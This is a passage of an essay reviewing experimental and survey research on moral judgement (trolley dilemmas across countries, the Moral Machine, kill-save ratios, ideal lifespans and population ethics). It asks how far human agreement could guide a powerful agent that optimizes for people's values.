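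The data don't include people without internet access. For *Small-scale utilitarianism*, Winking and Koster (2021) tested trolley problems in a village of about 350 Mayangna and Miskito farmers in Nicaragua. Some villagers heard the usual stories, and others heard versions about a cattle stampede. In the trolley stories, 94% said they would flip the switch and 78% said they would push the man, higher than in any of the 42 countries. When Winking and Koster later asked 120 villagers to rate these acts on a five-point scale, flipping the switch averaged 3.70 and pushing the man averaged 3.64, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The usual order was clearer in the stampede stories, but this village provides only weak evidence for a universal gap between Switch and Footbridge.

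The villagers also gave unusual reasons. One said that five deaths would be a heavy burden on the community, adding, "It's a lot of work to bury all of them."

The Yali of Papua, by contrast, accept the sacrifice less often than any other group on record. Winking and Koster report that the researchers who studied the Yali attributed this largely to fear of revenge by the victim's family. If so, the Yali's answers reflected the further consequences they expected from the killing as well as their moral judgement, contrary to Meier's assumption that trolley answers reflect moral judgement alone.

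Individual answers may not be very stable either. Winking and Koster questioned 47 villagers twice, and 8.5% declined to act the first time and 27.7% the second. *Your Morals Depend on Language* reports a classroom experiment with 725 students, in which 18% of those who read Footbridge in their native language would push the man, compared with 44% of those who read it in a foreign language. Pair agreement is therefore 70% in the native language and 51% in the foreign one. gjm expected gaps in meaning to produce this kind of instability, but here it appeared in a story about six people and a railway. Researchers who find it in an extreme case therefore can't assume that the extremity is the cause.

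### Force and intention

Footbridge differs from Switch in two ways, because the bystander uses physical force and also uses the man's death as a means. Bago and colleagues (2022), in *Situational factors shape moral judgments in the trolley dilemma*, separated these differences by repeating a 2009 American experiment in 45 countries. The 27,502 people who completed it each rated how acceptable one version of the sacrifice was, from 1 to 9, then rated a similar story about a speedboat and drowning swimmers.

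The researchers measured the effect of force by comparing using a pole to push the man off the bridge with dropping him from it by flipping a switch. They measured the effect of using his death as a means by comparing the drop with the ordinary Switch case. The table shows how many points each feature took off the average rating in three groups of countries: Western, Eastern (which includes Islamic countries), and Southern (largely Latin American).

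| Countries | Physical force | Death as a means |
|---|---|---|
| Western | 0.59 | 1.46 |
| Southern | 1.10 | 1.47 |
| Eastern | 0.85 | 0.99 |

Both features made the sacrifice less acceptable in all three groups, and the speedboat story gave the same result. *Beyond Trolleyology*, a review of research on moral dilemmas, reports that Bago and colleagues found a preference for Switch over Footbridge in all 45 countries.

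Western and Eastern participants may weigh the two features differently. Western participants penalized using a death as a means about two and a half times as heavily as physical force, while Eastern participants penalized the two almost equally. The Eastern estimates are too imprecise to settle whether the groups differ, but differences of this kind matter for optimization and can go unnoticed when groups share the same order.

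The American experiment had also found that force matters more when the death is a means. Bago and colleagues found strong evidence of this in the Western countries. In the Southern countries, the evidence for the trolley story fell just short of their threshold, but became strong once they included people who already knew about trolley problems. In the Eastern countries, the evidence was inconclusive either way. They also found no strong evidence that people in more collectivist countries are more sensitive to force and intention.

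The study's main weakness is that its planned analyses left out 81% of the participants. Many already knew about such dilemmas, and others failed attention checks or found the stories confusing. When Bago and colleagues repeated the analyses with everyone included, the main effects remained. Their participants were also mostly young and educated, but nearly two-thirds were women, while most of the Moral Machine's visitors were men. The difference between Switch and Footbridge is therefore unlikely to be limited to one sex.

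Bago and colleagues also compared trolley answers with scores on a questionnaire about two parts of utilitarian thinking: willingness to harm some people for the greater good, and equal concern for everyone's welfare, including that of distant strangers. Acceptance of the sacrifice correlated at 0.40 to 0.45 with willingness to harm but only at 0.05 to 0.20 with equal concern. Two people could therefore agree completely about trolleys and still want very different things from an agent that controlled a galaxy's resources, because the outcome would depend heavily on whose welfare the agent counted.

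### Nine attributes at once

*The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) describes the website's main feature, in which visitors decided what a self-driving car should do when its brakes fail and it must kill one of two groups. Each group had one to five members, drawn from twenty characters that included babies, doctors, criminals and pets. The website generated cases in sets of thirteen from about 26 million possibilities. It gathered 39.61 million decisions from 233 countries and territories.

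The cases varied nine attributes:

- humans or pets
- more lives or fewer
- young or old
- people crossing legally or illegally
- higher or lower social status
- fit or less fit
- women or men
- pedestrians or passengers
- staying on course or swerving

Because several attributes varied in each case, Awad and colleagues could estimate how much each one influenced the choice. They measured this as the difference in the chance of being spared between characters with an attribute and characters with its opposite. For age, the difference was 49 percentage points. Since one group always survives, people spared the younger characters about three times in four.

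The three strongest preferences worldwide were for sparing humans over pets, more lives over fewer and the young over the old. None of the six personal characteristics examined, including age, income and religious belief, reversed any of the nine preferences. Men and women both favoured sparing women, for example, though women did so more strongly.

Even a strong average preference leaves plenty of disagreement. If people spare the young about three times in four, two decisions picked at random favour the same age group only about 62% of the time. Some of the variation comes from other details of the cases, such as who was crossing illegally, so this figure is a rough guide to how often two people would agree about the same accident.

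#### Three groups of countries

Awad and colleagues then grouped 130 countries by the similarity of their preferences into three clusters, which Bago and colleagues later used. The Western cluster contains North America and much of Europe. The Eastern cluster includes Japan, Taiwan, Indonesia, Pakistan and Saudi Arabia. The Southern cluster consists of Latin America along with France and some places that France once governed.

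The preferences for sparing the young and people of high status were much weaker in the Eastern cluster and stronger in the Southern one. Southern countries also had a much weaker preference for sparing humans over pets, and unusually strong preferences for sparing women and fit people. Only two preferences were about equally strong in all three clusters: a weak one for pedestrians over passengers and a moderate one for people who crossed legally. The strongest preferences worldwide therefore varied more between clusters than these two did.

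Some differences between countries match differences in their institutions. People in countries with weaker legal institutions were more forgiving of pedestrians who crossed illegally, and people in more unequal countries favoured high-status people more. People in individualistic cultures put more weight on the number of lives. Awad and colleagues took such patterns as a sign that their data were reliable even though the sample was self-selected. The patterns suggest that the answers were more than noise, but the volunteers' preferences could still be systematically stronger or weaker than those of their compatriots.

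### When equal treatment is an option

The design forced visitors to favour one group over another, so someone who thought a car should ignore whether a pedestrian is a man or a woman could not say so directly. Bigman and Gray (2020), in *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, tested how much this constraint affected the answers of 2,352 people in Britain and the United States. Some had to choose which of two groups a car should save, and others could also choose to treat both equally. Of those who had to choose between men and women, 87.7% saved the women, but 97.9% chose equal treatment when it was an option.

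Pair agreement is 78% for the forced choice and 96% when equal treatment is available. People therefore agree more than the forced choice suggested, and on something different. An agent that optimized for the forced-choice preference would systematically sacrifice men, which almost nobody wanted in the group that could choose equal treatment.

In a further study, Bigman and Gray reworded the third option so that the car decided whom to save and whom to kill without considering personal features. Large majorities still wanted it to ignore gender (92.6%), fitness (88.8%) and status (84.7%), but 53.1% wanted it to favour people who obeyed the law. In another study, 89.9% preferred a car that considered only features of the situation, such as the number of lives, over one that also considered who the people were.

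Awad, Dsouza and colleagues objected in *Reply to: Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles* that the first study's wording made equal treatment too attractive. The options that favoured one group mentioned killing, but the equal-treatment option mentioned only treating lives equally. It could have read "indiscriminately kill children and elderly people". With the rewording in the second study, support for equal treatment fell by 16 to 27 percentage points on half of the questions.

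They also had unpublished data from 585,531 visitors, who had used sliders to show how much each attribute should count, with the middle meaning equal treatment. The middle was the most common position for gender, fitness, swerving and the choice between pedestrians and passengers. For species, number of lives, age and obeying the law, most people leaned clearly to one side. Social status was the exception, because visitors had favoured high-status characters when choosing between accidents but most commonly chose equal treatment on the slider. Each slider started at a position estimated from the visitor's own earlier choices, so the test wasn't neutral, though nearly everyone moved at least one.

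These results leave little doubt that most people want cars to ignore gender and status. They don't settle what people think about age, since a clear majority of Bigman and Gray's participants wanted equal treatment, but most visitors who used the sliders favoured the young.

A car that must hit either a man or a woman needs a rule for choosing, even if it is meant to treat them equally. Paulo, Kirchmair and Bigman (2025), in *Impartiality Preferences in Sacrificial Moral Dilemmas Involving Autonomous Vehicles*, asked 102 people to choose between favouring a group and following an impartial rule, presenting one of three impartial rules at a time. Under these rules, the car would stay on course whoever was in the way, choose at random, or alternate between the two kinds of victim. People chose the impartial rule 76% of the time when it was to stay on course, 67% when it was random choice and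 61% when it was alternation. They chose impartiality 90% of the time when the victims differed in gender and 74% when they differed in status, but only 41% when they differed in age.

The sample was small, but the result shows why agreement on equal treatment is incomplete in Sunstein's sense. Until someone has to program a self-driving car, people can support equal treatment without deciding what it requires.

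### From shared order to strength of preference

The Moral Machine measures how often an attribute changes people's choices, not how much they would give up for it. A gap of about 50 percentage points between young and old could arise because everyone moderately prefers to save the young, but other details often override that preference. It could also arise if half the population always saved the young and the other half ignored age. The average would be the same, but the two populations would want quite different things from someone with the power to decide who lives.

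An agent that optimizes across a whole society needs to know how much people value saving one group relative to another. Suppose A values saving one child as much as saving two elderly people, while B values it as much as saving ten. Both would save one child over one elderly person, and both would save more people of the same age rather than fewer. Now suppose each million in a health budget can save either one child or five elderly people. A would spend the entire budget on the elderly, and B would spend it all on children. On A's scale, B's plan achieves two-fifths of what was possible, and on B's scale, A's plan achieves half. The surveys can establish that both people prefer to save the young, but how each would spend the budget depends on whether they value saving a child more or less than saving five elderly people.

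In the trolley cases Switch, Loop and Footbridge, one person dies and five live if the bystander acts. A value scale that counts only survivors would therefore rank all three equally. The order that people share in all 42 countries must reflect how someone brings about an outcome, and it is not evidence of which outcomes they would rank highest. Someone might love the world that an agent plans to build and still object strongly to what it would do to build it.

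Trolley cases are unusual, but they are not extreme in the sense that matters for optimization, because they involve a handful of people and a result that anyone can picture. In the footbridge case, two ordinary principles conflict more sharply than they usually do, and people already split almost evenly over it at the scale of a single accident.

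## Experiments that raise the stakes

Someone who refuses to push a man off a footbridge to save five people might change their mind if five hundred people were on the track, or five million. Experiments that keep the dilemma but vary the number of lives at stake therefore test more directly than opinion surveys how agreement changes as a case becomes more extreme. Most of these experiments stop at a few hundred lives.

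### Rules with a breaking point

Deontologists believe that some acts, such as killing an innocent person, can be wrong even when they lead to the best result. An absolutist deontologist would refuse to kill one person even to save a large city. A threshold deontologist would also refuse in most cases, but thinks killing becomes permissible once enough is at stake. A simple consequentialist, who judges acts only by their results, would kill one person to save two.

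Philosophers who accept a threshold usually set it very high. *Trolley Problems Reimagined*, by Nelkin, McKenzie and colleagues, cites Nozick on "catastrophic moral horror" and Michael Walzer on "supreme emergency". *Principled Moral Sentiment and the Flexibility of Moral Judgment and Decision Making* (Bartels, 2008) quotes the legal philosopher Charles Fried, who held the more radical view that killing an innocent person to save a whole nation falls outside the usual categories of right and wrong. If so, "wrong" has something like the open texture that Waismann found in "cat", and people who agree about catastrophes may not be agreeing about right and wrong.

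### Killing one to save two, or a hundred

Ryazanov, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond killing one to save five*, looked for thresholds in ordinary people. In their first study, 110 people recruited online read about Harry, who can save a group from a terrorist attack only by carrying out a plan that requires a bystander's death. Each person read one version and rated their confidence that Harry should carry out the plan, from −5 (very confident he should not) to 5 (very confident he should). In the table, any rating above zero counts as a vote to act, and pair agreement is calculated from these votes.

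| Harry's plan | Average rating | Would act | Pair agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kills 99 to save 100 | −2.2 | 27% | 61% |
| Kills 1 to save 2 | 0.1 | 48% | 50% |
| Kills 1 to save 100 | 2.2 | 80% | 68% |
| Has a 2% chance of killing 1 and saves 2 | 2.0 | 81% | 70% |

Agreement was lowest over killing one person to save two, where people split almost evenly. Most rejected killing 99 to save 100, while most accepted killing one to save 100. These figures are rough because each version had fewer than thirty participants, and the true share who would kill one to save 100 could plausibly be anywhere from 62% to 91%. The ratings did not converge as the plan saved more people. Their standard deviation was 2.5 when it saved two and 2.9 when it saved 100, which suggests that a few people remained firmly opposed.

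A population of only simple consequentialists and absolutists would split the same way in every version, because the consequentialists would always act and the absolutists never would. Since the share willing to act rose from 27% to 80%, roughly half of the participants probably have a threshold between the stakes in those two versions. But each participant answered only once, so the study didn't measure any individual's threshold.

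In *Sidetracked by trolleys*, Kahane (2015) warns against treating ordinary people's answers to such dilemmas as evidence of a moral theory, since commonsense moral ideas may explain them better. Ryazanov and colleagues acknowledge that their data fit threshold deontology but do not show that it causes people's judgments. Cohen and Ahn proposed another explanation, that people choose whatever they personally value most. For measuring agreement, the explanation matters less than whether a person's answer changes at some number and whether other people's answers change at a similar number.

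### When both sides grow

Killing 99 to save 100 and killing one to save two both leave one more person alive, but people judged them very differently. This suggests that they respond to the ratio of lives saved to lives ended, not the difference. Ryazanov and colleagues tested this by keeping the ratio at two while increasing the numbers. One group of 135 people judged Harry's plan. Another group of 129 read about Bob, who can stop a misfired missile from hitting a house only by causing an explosion that will kill people standing in a field.

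| Share who would act | Kill 1 to save 2 | Kill 10 to save 20 | Kill 100 to save 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harry's plan | 49% | 48% | 59% |
| Bob's explosion | 80% | 80% | 77% |

The differences within each row are small enough to be due to chance. The samples were too small to rule out a slight effect of the net number of lives saved, but any effect is much weaker than that of the ratio. Nelkin and colleagues think people may be reasoning well, since killing 100 to save 200 seems equivalent to a hundred separate trades of one life for two.

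If this pattern continues at much larger numbers, enormous stakes would not necessarily make people agree more. They might split over killing a billion people to save two billion just as they do over killing one to save two, though nobody appears to have asked them this.

Changing the story affected answers about as much as raising the number Harry saves from two to 100. When one death saved two people, 49% thought Harry should act and 80% thought Bob should. Ryazanov and colleagues note that people tend to be more willing to act in concrete stories than in abstract ones. But Harry's plan also requires the bystander's death, whereas the deaths in the field are a side effect, and that distinction already affects answers to ordinary trolley cases.

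Jiang and Harvey, whose English and Chinese participants were less willing to push the man than to flip the switch, also varied how badly the train would hurt people. In one version, anyone it hit would die, and in the other, they would be severely injured but without life-changing consequences. Jiang and Harvey expected people to be more reluctant to act when lives were at stake, because deaths provoke stronger emotions. They found no significant effect of severity in either sample of 94 people. The same participants judged both versions, so they could notice the difference.

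This result fits the ratio pattern. Replacing injury with death makes the outcome worse for the one person and the five alike, so the balance between them stays about the same. The experiment suggests that both English and Chinese people can give similar answers when the stakes grow on both sides, but it provides no evidence about what happens when they grow on only one.

### Uncertain deaths and uncertain rescues

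In real decisions, people rarely know exactly who will live and who will die. Ryazanov and colleagues therefore used an expected ratio, which is the expected number of people saved divided by the expected number killed. A 1% chance of killing 100 people counts as one expected death, so taking that risk to save five people for certain has an expected ratio of five.

In the third study, 616 people judged versions of Bob's choice in which the explosion ranged from a 1% chance of killing a large group to a 100% chance of killing a small one. When the expected ratio was fixed, these probabilities made no detectable difference. The share who would act was 72% at a ratio of 1.25, 74% at a ratio of two and 88% at a ratio of five, so pair agreement rose from 60% to 62% and then 79%. Unlike in Harry's story, the standard deviation of the ratings also fell, from 2.75 to 2.13. Part of that drop may come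 from the scale, because ratings near the top have less room to vary.

In the fourth study, with 603 people, the deaths in the field were certain but the missile might miss the house. The table compares a missile that will certainly hit with one that has a 1% chance of hitting a hundred times as many people.

| Expected ratio | Certain to hit: would act | Pair agreement | 1% chance of hitting: would act | Pair agreement |
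|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.25 | 72% | 60% | 27% | 61% |
| 2 | 87% | 77% | 50% | 50% |
| 5 | 93% | 87% | 44% | 51% |

People agree more at higher ratios when the missile is certain to hit, but they split about evenly at the two higher ratios when it will probably miss. Most people would kill four to save five who would otherwise die, but only 27% would kill four to remove a 1% risk to 500. Each percentage is based on about forty people, so the figures are imprecise, but probability had a large effect across the whole study.

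Ryazanov and colleagues suggest two reasons. People often prefer a sure gain to a gamble with the same expected value. They may also think the duty not to kill is strict, whereas the duty to help leaves some choice about whom to help and how. In that case, nobody is obliged to kill to save people who would probably have been fine anyway.

An agent that maximized expected lives would ignore this distinction and kill the four in both cases, though most people oppose this in the second. This matters for extreme cases because their benefits are usually speculative. A proposal to sacrifice people now for the sake of a flourishing galaxy is more like the missile that will probably miss than the one that will certainly hit, so even people who agree about catastrophes that are certain to happen could disagree about it.

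### Catastrophe versions

In *Moral dilemmas and moral rules*, Nichols and Mallon distinguished whether an act breaks a moral rule from whether it is wrong all things considered. According to Bartels, one of their cases was a version of the footbridge in which billions of people would die from a virus unless someone pushed the man. In this case, 68% of participants said that pushing him would break a moral rule, but only 24% said that it would be wrong all things considered. Two participants chosen at random would agree about the rule 56% of the time and about the overall verdict 64% of the time. So people can agree on what to do in a catastrophe while disagreeing about whether doing it breaks a moral rule.

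Still, almost a quarter of participants thought it wrong to kill one man to save billions, about the same as the fifth who would not have Harry kill one person to save 100. The samples and stories differ, so the comparison is loose, but it gives no sign that agreement keeps growing once the stakes are high.

Bartels raised the stakes much less. His 71 undergraduates each judged 14 dilemmas, some in a standard version in which one death would typically save five people, and some in a "catastrophe" version in which it would save nineteen. On a scale from 0 (firm refusal to act) to 1 (firm willingness), the average answer rose from 0.45 to 0.54.

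The same increase in stakes can have opposite effects on agreement, depending on how people judged the smaller case. Willingness to push the man off the footbridge rose from 0.10 to 0.27, closer to the middle of the scale, which left more room for disagreement. In another dilemma, a hospital watchman can divert deadly fumes from a room with several patients to a room with one. Willingness to divert them rose from 0.65 to 0.80, which left less room for disagreement.

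Tassy, Oullier and colleagues (2013), in *Discrepancies between Judgment and Choice of Action in Moral Dilemmas*, found a similar movement towards the middle. As the number of lives saved increased, a participant's probability of choosing the utilitarian option rose from 0.30 to 0.58. If those probabilities are treated as shares of the participants, pair agreement fell from 58% to 51%. Ryazanov and colleagues object that participants in this study chose which of two groups to save, so nobody had to kill anyone.

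They make a different objection to Trémolière and Bonnefon (2014), in *Efficient Kill–Save Ratios Ease Up the Cognitive Demands on Counterintuitive Moral Utilitarianism*. Trémolière and Bonnefon tested the theory that accepting killing one person to save several takes mental effort, because people's first reaction is to refuse. They used time pressure and a competing mental task to make deliberation harder, and found that accepting the killing can become effortless if it saves enough people, such as 500. This suggests that people far beyond their threshold may answer without much inner conflict.

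But in some of the scenarios, everyone would die if nobody acted, including the person to be killed. Refusing to kill that person would save no one, so even people who strongly object to killing have a reason to accept it. Ryazanov and colleagues therefore don't count these scenarios as true sacrifices.

The objection also applies to about half of Bartels's dilemmas. In one, villagers hiding from soldiers must smother a crying baby, who will otherwise die with everyone else. But in six of the 14, the victim would clearly survive if nobody acted. The average for those six rose from 0.45 to 0.53, almost exactly as much as the average for all 14, so the doomed victims don't explain Bartels's result.

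### Whether people can picture the numbers

People's answers to questions about billions may reflect the limits of their imagination more than their values. People tend to respond in much the same way to problems of very different sizes, which is called scope insensitivity. In a well-known survey from the early 1990s, William Desvousges and colleagues asked people how much they would pay for nets to keep migrating birds from drowning in oil ponds. On average, those told that the nets would save 2,000 birds said $80, those told 20,000 said $78, and those told 200,000 said $88.

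People were therefore willing to pay only 10% more to save a hundred times as many birds. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman and colleagues suggested that people were picturing a single exhausted bird with its feathers soaked in oil, and offering a sum that matched how the picture made them feel. People also have limited budgets, and some may see the payment as a donation to a good cause, so the number of birds hardly matters to them. But few would say on reflection that saving another 198,000 birds is worth eight dollars more.

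Scope insensitivity may not explain why the answers stayed flat between killing one to save two and killing 100 to save 200. The harm grew along with the benefit, so someone who pictured both numbers perfectly could give the same answer each time. Scope insensitivity is a better explanation when only the benefit grows. People who refuse to kill one person to save billions may hold an absolute rule, in which case larger numbers will never persuade them. But they may also respond to "a hundred" and "billions" alike as "a lot of people", and agreement might grow if they could picture the difference.

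To test this, researchers could show the same person both numbers and ask for a comparison. Bartels did something similar with policies. In one case, a new disease will kill 600 children unless an official approves a vaccine that will itself kill 480. Some participants had said that causing such deaths is unacceptable however great the benefits. When they judged the decision to vaccinate on its own, their average approval was 2.2 on a scale from 1 to 8. In a separate experiment, people with the same conviction saw it next to the decision not to vaccinate and rated it 5.2 on average.

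Comparison also narrowed the gap between the two groups from 2.1 points to 0.9. Those without the absolute conviction rated the vaccination 4.3 on its own and 6.1 next to the alternative. Many people who say "no matter how great the benefits" apparently don't mean it literally, or don't keep to it when they see the consequences of refusing.

The side-by-side answers may not be the true ones, because putting two totals next to each other draws attention to numbers, and other presentations draw attention elsewhere. Bartels also wrote vivid versions of the 14 dilemmas that described the victim begging or struggling. These lowered the average from 0.45 to 0.37, almost as much as saving fourteen more people raised it. On reflection, a person would presumably consider both the begging and the fourteen lives, but none of these experiments shows how much weight each would get.

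### A model with one threshold per person

A simple model can explain why larger stakes sometimes increase agreement and sometimes reduce it. Suppose each person accepts a killing once the ratio of lives saved to lives ended reaches their personal threshold. Agreement between pairs of people is then lowest at the median threshold, where half would accept the killing and half would reject it.

Imagine 100 people with the thresholds implied by this table, including five absolutists who would never act.

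| Lives saved per life ended | Would act | Pair agreement |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10 | 82% |
| 5 | 30 | 58% |
| 10 | 50 | 50% |
| 20 | 70 | 58% |
| 100 | 90 | 82% |
| 1,000 | 95 | 91% |

As the ratio rises from two to ten, these people agree less. As it rises further, they agree more, although the cases keep getting more extreme. The more tightly the thresholds cluster around ten, the narrower the range of ratios over which people disagree.

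Some distributions of thresholds can make disagreement last much longer. If half the population had a threshold of two and the other half a threshold of 10,000, pair agreement would stay at 50% for every ratio from two up to 10,000. Absolutists also limit how far agreement can rise. If they make up a fifth of the population, pair agreement can't exceed 68% however many lives are at stake, unless the case stops being a choice between killing and letting people die.

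The median threshold also depends on the dilemma. It seems to be close to two for Harry's plan. Bartels's students appear to have had a median above nineteen for the footbridge and below five for the hospital fumes, which would explain why their answers moved towards an even split in the first case and away from it in the second. Real answers are noisier than in the model, since they change with wording and mood, and the same person could have different thresholds for trades that are arithmetically the same.

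In these dilemmas, agreement falls as the stakes approach most people's thresholds and rises again once the stakes are well past them. A researcher who stopped at five lives could see only the fall and wrongly predict irreconcilable disagreement at a thousand.

### Preventing a disaster and building an ideal

The later rise in agreement depends on a special feature of catastrophe dilemmas, where the harm stays fixed while the benefit grows and everyone counts the benefit in favour of acting. Suppose A thinks that killing one person is as bad as letting three die, while B thinks it is as bad as letting 300 die. They disagree when the killing would save between three and 300 people. Above 300 both favour killing, although B's objection to it is a hundred times stronger than A's.

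An agent that builds an ideal world faces a different kind of choice. Suppose A wants happiness machines and B wants autonomous scholars and artists. Doubling the available resources doubles what each could have, so neither has a new reason to accept the other's plan. This is closer to killing 100 to save 200, where the numbers killed and saved both grow and people stay as divided as before. If A's and B's values are linear in resources, the amount each stands to lose also grows with the resources.

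People with very different goals can all want to prevent a catastrophe, because almost any goal requires someone to be alive to pursue it. Their agreement could therefore be a good guide to what a powerful agent should avoid, at least where the danger is clear and the remedy is reliable. It is a much poorer guide to what the agent should do once the danger has passed and A and B have to decide what to build with the galaxies they saved.

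## What people say about ideal lives and very large populations

Economists have often assumed that people want as much of any good thing as they can get. If that were true, an agent with enormous means would only have to find out what people consider good and supply as much of it as possible. Hornsey, Bain and colleagues tested this assumption in *How much is enough in a perfect world?* (2018). They asked 2,392 people in nine countries and regions, including Peru, Russia, India and the United States, how much happiness, pleasure, freedom, health and self-esteem they would choose, on scales from 0 to 100, if they could have any amount. They then repeated the survey in 27 countries and analysed the answers of 5,650 people who had passed an attention check.

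Most people chose ideals well below the maximum, and average ideals mostly fell between 70 and 80. In the first study, more than a third of participants chose complete health, but fewer than one in ten chose complete happiness. Participants' ideal IQ averaged 123 (100 is normal). Their median ideal lifespan was 90 years with ordinary ageing and 120 with a pill that guaranteed eternal youth. Given the pill, 29.3% wanted to live forever. If everyone else is counted as not wanting to, two randomly chosen participants would agree about living forever 59% of the time.

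Hornsey and colleagues expected more moderation in what they called holistic cultures, those shaped mainly by Buddhism, Confucianism, Hinduism, Jainism or Taoism. They theorized that people in these cultures tend to see good and bad experiences as bound together and always changing, so pursuing one without the other makes less sense to them.

| | Other cultures | Holistic cultures |
|---|---|---|
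| Personal ideals, nine regions | 80.0 | 74.4 |
| Personal ideals, 27 countries | 78.2 | 71.8 |
| Ideals for society, nine regions | 72.6 | 71.2 |
| Median ideal lifespan, normal ageing | 90 | 85 |
| Median ideal lifespan, eternal youth | 150 | 100 |

The gap in personal ideals is consistent but small compared with the differences between individuals. If answers are roughly normally distributed, a random person from a holistic culture has a lower ideal than a random person from a non-holistic culture only about 61% of the time. Neither study found a reliable gap in ideals for society, which covered nine things such as equality, morality and freedom from crime.

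In *Happiness Maximization Is a WEIRD Way of Living*, Krys, Kostoula, van Tilburg and colleagues (2024) reanalysed two large studies of how satisfied people in 61 countries would ideally like to be with their lives. They concluded that societies whose members try to maximize happiness tend to be WEIRD: Western, educated, industrialized, rich and democratic. Hornsey and colleagues' averages fit this poorly. In their larger study, the highest personal ideals came from Mexico, Brazil, the Philippines and Indonesia, while Germany and Sweden scored below China. The two teams measured different things, since life satisfaction is only one of the goods a person might want in full. PsyPost's *Happiness maximization appears to be a culturally specific preference*, a news report on the reanalysis, suggests following countries over time to see whether people value happiness differently as they grow richer.

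### Rejecting the extreme or failing to picture it

Some of this moderation comes from the wording. The top of the happiness scale meant "only happiness, no sadness ever", so anyone who would want to grieve for a dead friend had to answer below 100. Such a person gives up some happiness mainly to keep something else she values. Complete health requires no similar sacrifice, which may be why so many more people chose it.

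The lifespan answers look more like a failure of imagination. A 119-year-old with the body of a 25-year-old would probably want another year, and probably another after that. People who answer "120" may be adding a generous margin to the longest lives they have heard of. Between the two studies, the median answer with eternal youth also rose from 150 years to 500 in Peru and fell from about 200 to 120 in China. Each figure comes from only two or three hundred people, but settled preferences would be unlikely to change that much. The IQ question came with a diagram whose highest label was "exceptionally gifted", at 160, which may have discouraged people from imagining anything higher.

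Hornsey and colleagues considered another explanation, that people in some cultures avoid the ends of any scale. They gave three reasons to doubt it. First, the gap between cultures also appeared when people wrote in their ideal lifespan and IQ without a scale, though the IQ gap was tiny in the larger study. Second, Indonesians and Filipinos, whose cultures are collectivist but not holistic, gave some of the highest personal ideals. Third, a general habit of choosing the middle should have lowered holistic cultures' ideals for society too. The third reason is the weakest because, as the researchers acknowledged, people may have found a perfect society too abstract to judge, and the resulting noise could hide a real difference.

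People probably want some sadness in their lives, or at least the capacity for it. Their answers about lifespan are much weaker evidence of a limit on how long they want to live, because they could keep raising those answers as they got used to living longer.

### How many happy people outweigh one unhappy person

Questions about whole populations are even further from experience, and people can disagree about the basics. In *Survey Results: Suffering Vs. Oblivion* (2016), Scott Alexander wrote that he had run into people who rejected preferences he had thought self-evident, often about whether a life of suffering is better or worse than no life at all.

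*Population ethical intuitions* (Caviola, Althaus and colleagues, 2022) reports nine online experiments with 5,776 Americans. In the first, participants imagined a world of 1,000 people. Some felt constantly as if they were falling in love, and the rest as if they were being tortured. Participants said what share would have to be happy for the world to be better than no world at all, and the average answer was 76%. A second group answered the same question about the share of happy time in each person's life, and the average was 75%.

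Participants varied widely around these averages. The standard deviation for the world of 1,000 was 17 percentage points, so it was quite ordinary for one participant (A) to require that 59% of people be happy and another (B) to require 93%. A thinks about 1.4 happy people make up for an unhappy one, and B thinks it takes more than twelve. If 80% of the people in a world are happy, A is glad that it exists, and B would prefer an empty universe. Doubling that world's population makes it better in A's view and worse in B's.

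A and B would still agree about the best possible world of 1,000 people, because everyone in it would be happy. Their ratios matter only when some suffering is unavoidable or when preventing it takes resources that could be used elsewhere. A powerful agent might therefore make their disagreement less important, at least if it could remove suffering completely.

A harder problem is that some people think no ratio of happiness to suffering is high enough. The Center for Reducing Suffering's *Popular views of population ethics imply a priority on preventing worst-case outcomes* cites a survey of 99 people in which about 45% would not accept a minute of extreme suffering for any number of extra happy years. If they judged worlds as they judge their own lives, they would consider a world with one such minute worse than no world at all, however much happiness it contained. The article also cites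 a pilot study by Caviola and colleagues that asked people how many happy people a new world would need for each unhappy one before they would press a button to create it. The average was about 100, far above the ratio of three for judging whether a world is worth having. Some of that increase may come from people's reluctance to cause the suffering themselves, and a few very large answers can also raise an average.

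#### What the ratio measures

Torture might be more intense than love. To test this, Caviola and colleagues told another group that the happy and unhappy experiences were mild and exactly equal in intensity, so that an hour of each would cancel out. The average share of happy people that participants required fell to 62%. The most common answer was 51%, and 37% of participants answered 50% or 51%, which is what anyone who weighs happiness and suffering equally should say. Others raised the average by requiring a much larger majority of happy people.

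Participants also didn't add up happiness the way the researchers' scale implied. The scale ran from −100 for the worst suffering imaginable to +100 for the greatest bliss, with mild feelings at −1 and +1. The last column below shows the share of happy people at which the scores would add up to zero.

| Happy people | Unhappy people | Average share required | Share at which scores balance |
|---|---|---|---|
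| Extremely happy | Extremely unhappy | 72% | 50% |
| Mildly happy | Extremely unhappy | 82% | 99% |
| Extremely happy | Mildly unhappy | 62% | 1% |
| Mildly happy | Mildly unhappy | 65% | 50% |

By simple addition, one person in ecstasy outweighs 99 who are very slightly unhappy. Participants still wanted a clear majority of people to be in ecstasy. Intensity affected their answers, but far less than the scale implied. They may have thought a world fails if most of its inhabitants are even slightly unhappy, or they may have ignored the numbers.

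The Unjournal, which commissions public reviews of research, asked two experts to evaluate the experiments. Reinstein reports in a summary of the reviews that one of them, Stijn Bruers, suspected the wording had affected the results. The researchers asked only when a world becomes "overall positive". If they had also asked when it becomes overall negative, people might have required a large majority of unhappy people. That would mean people treat happiness and suffering alike and are just reluctant to call a mixed world either good or bad. Nobody seems to have asked the second question.

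The other evaluator, who was anonymous, objected to saying what "people believe" when the figure is an average of conflicting moral positions. This criticism is right, and it matters especially here because an agent that optimized for the average ratio could build a world that A considered far too cautious and B considered monstrous.

### Creating people

The philosopher Jan Narveson wrote that we are "in favor of making people happy, but neutral about making happy people." Many philosophers find this intuitive but still think it is bad to create someone who will suffer, a combination of views called the Asymmetry. Whether people accept it greatly affects what they would want done with a galaxy, since someone who sees no value in adding happy people has little reason to fill one.

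Caviola and colleagues found little sign of the Asymmetry. Participants imagined a world of a million people whose lives were exactly neutral, then rated the effect of adding one person on a scale from 1 (much worse) to 7 (much better), with 4 meaning no difference. Adding an extremely happy person averaged 5.06 and adding an extremely unhappy one averaged 3.08, almost equally far from 4. Ratings were similarly balanced when the world began empty or already had ten billion people, although participants thought one more person mattered less in the world of ten billion.

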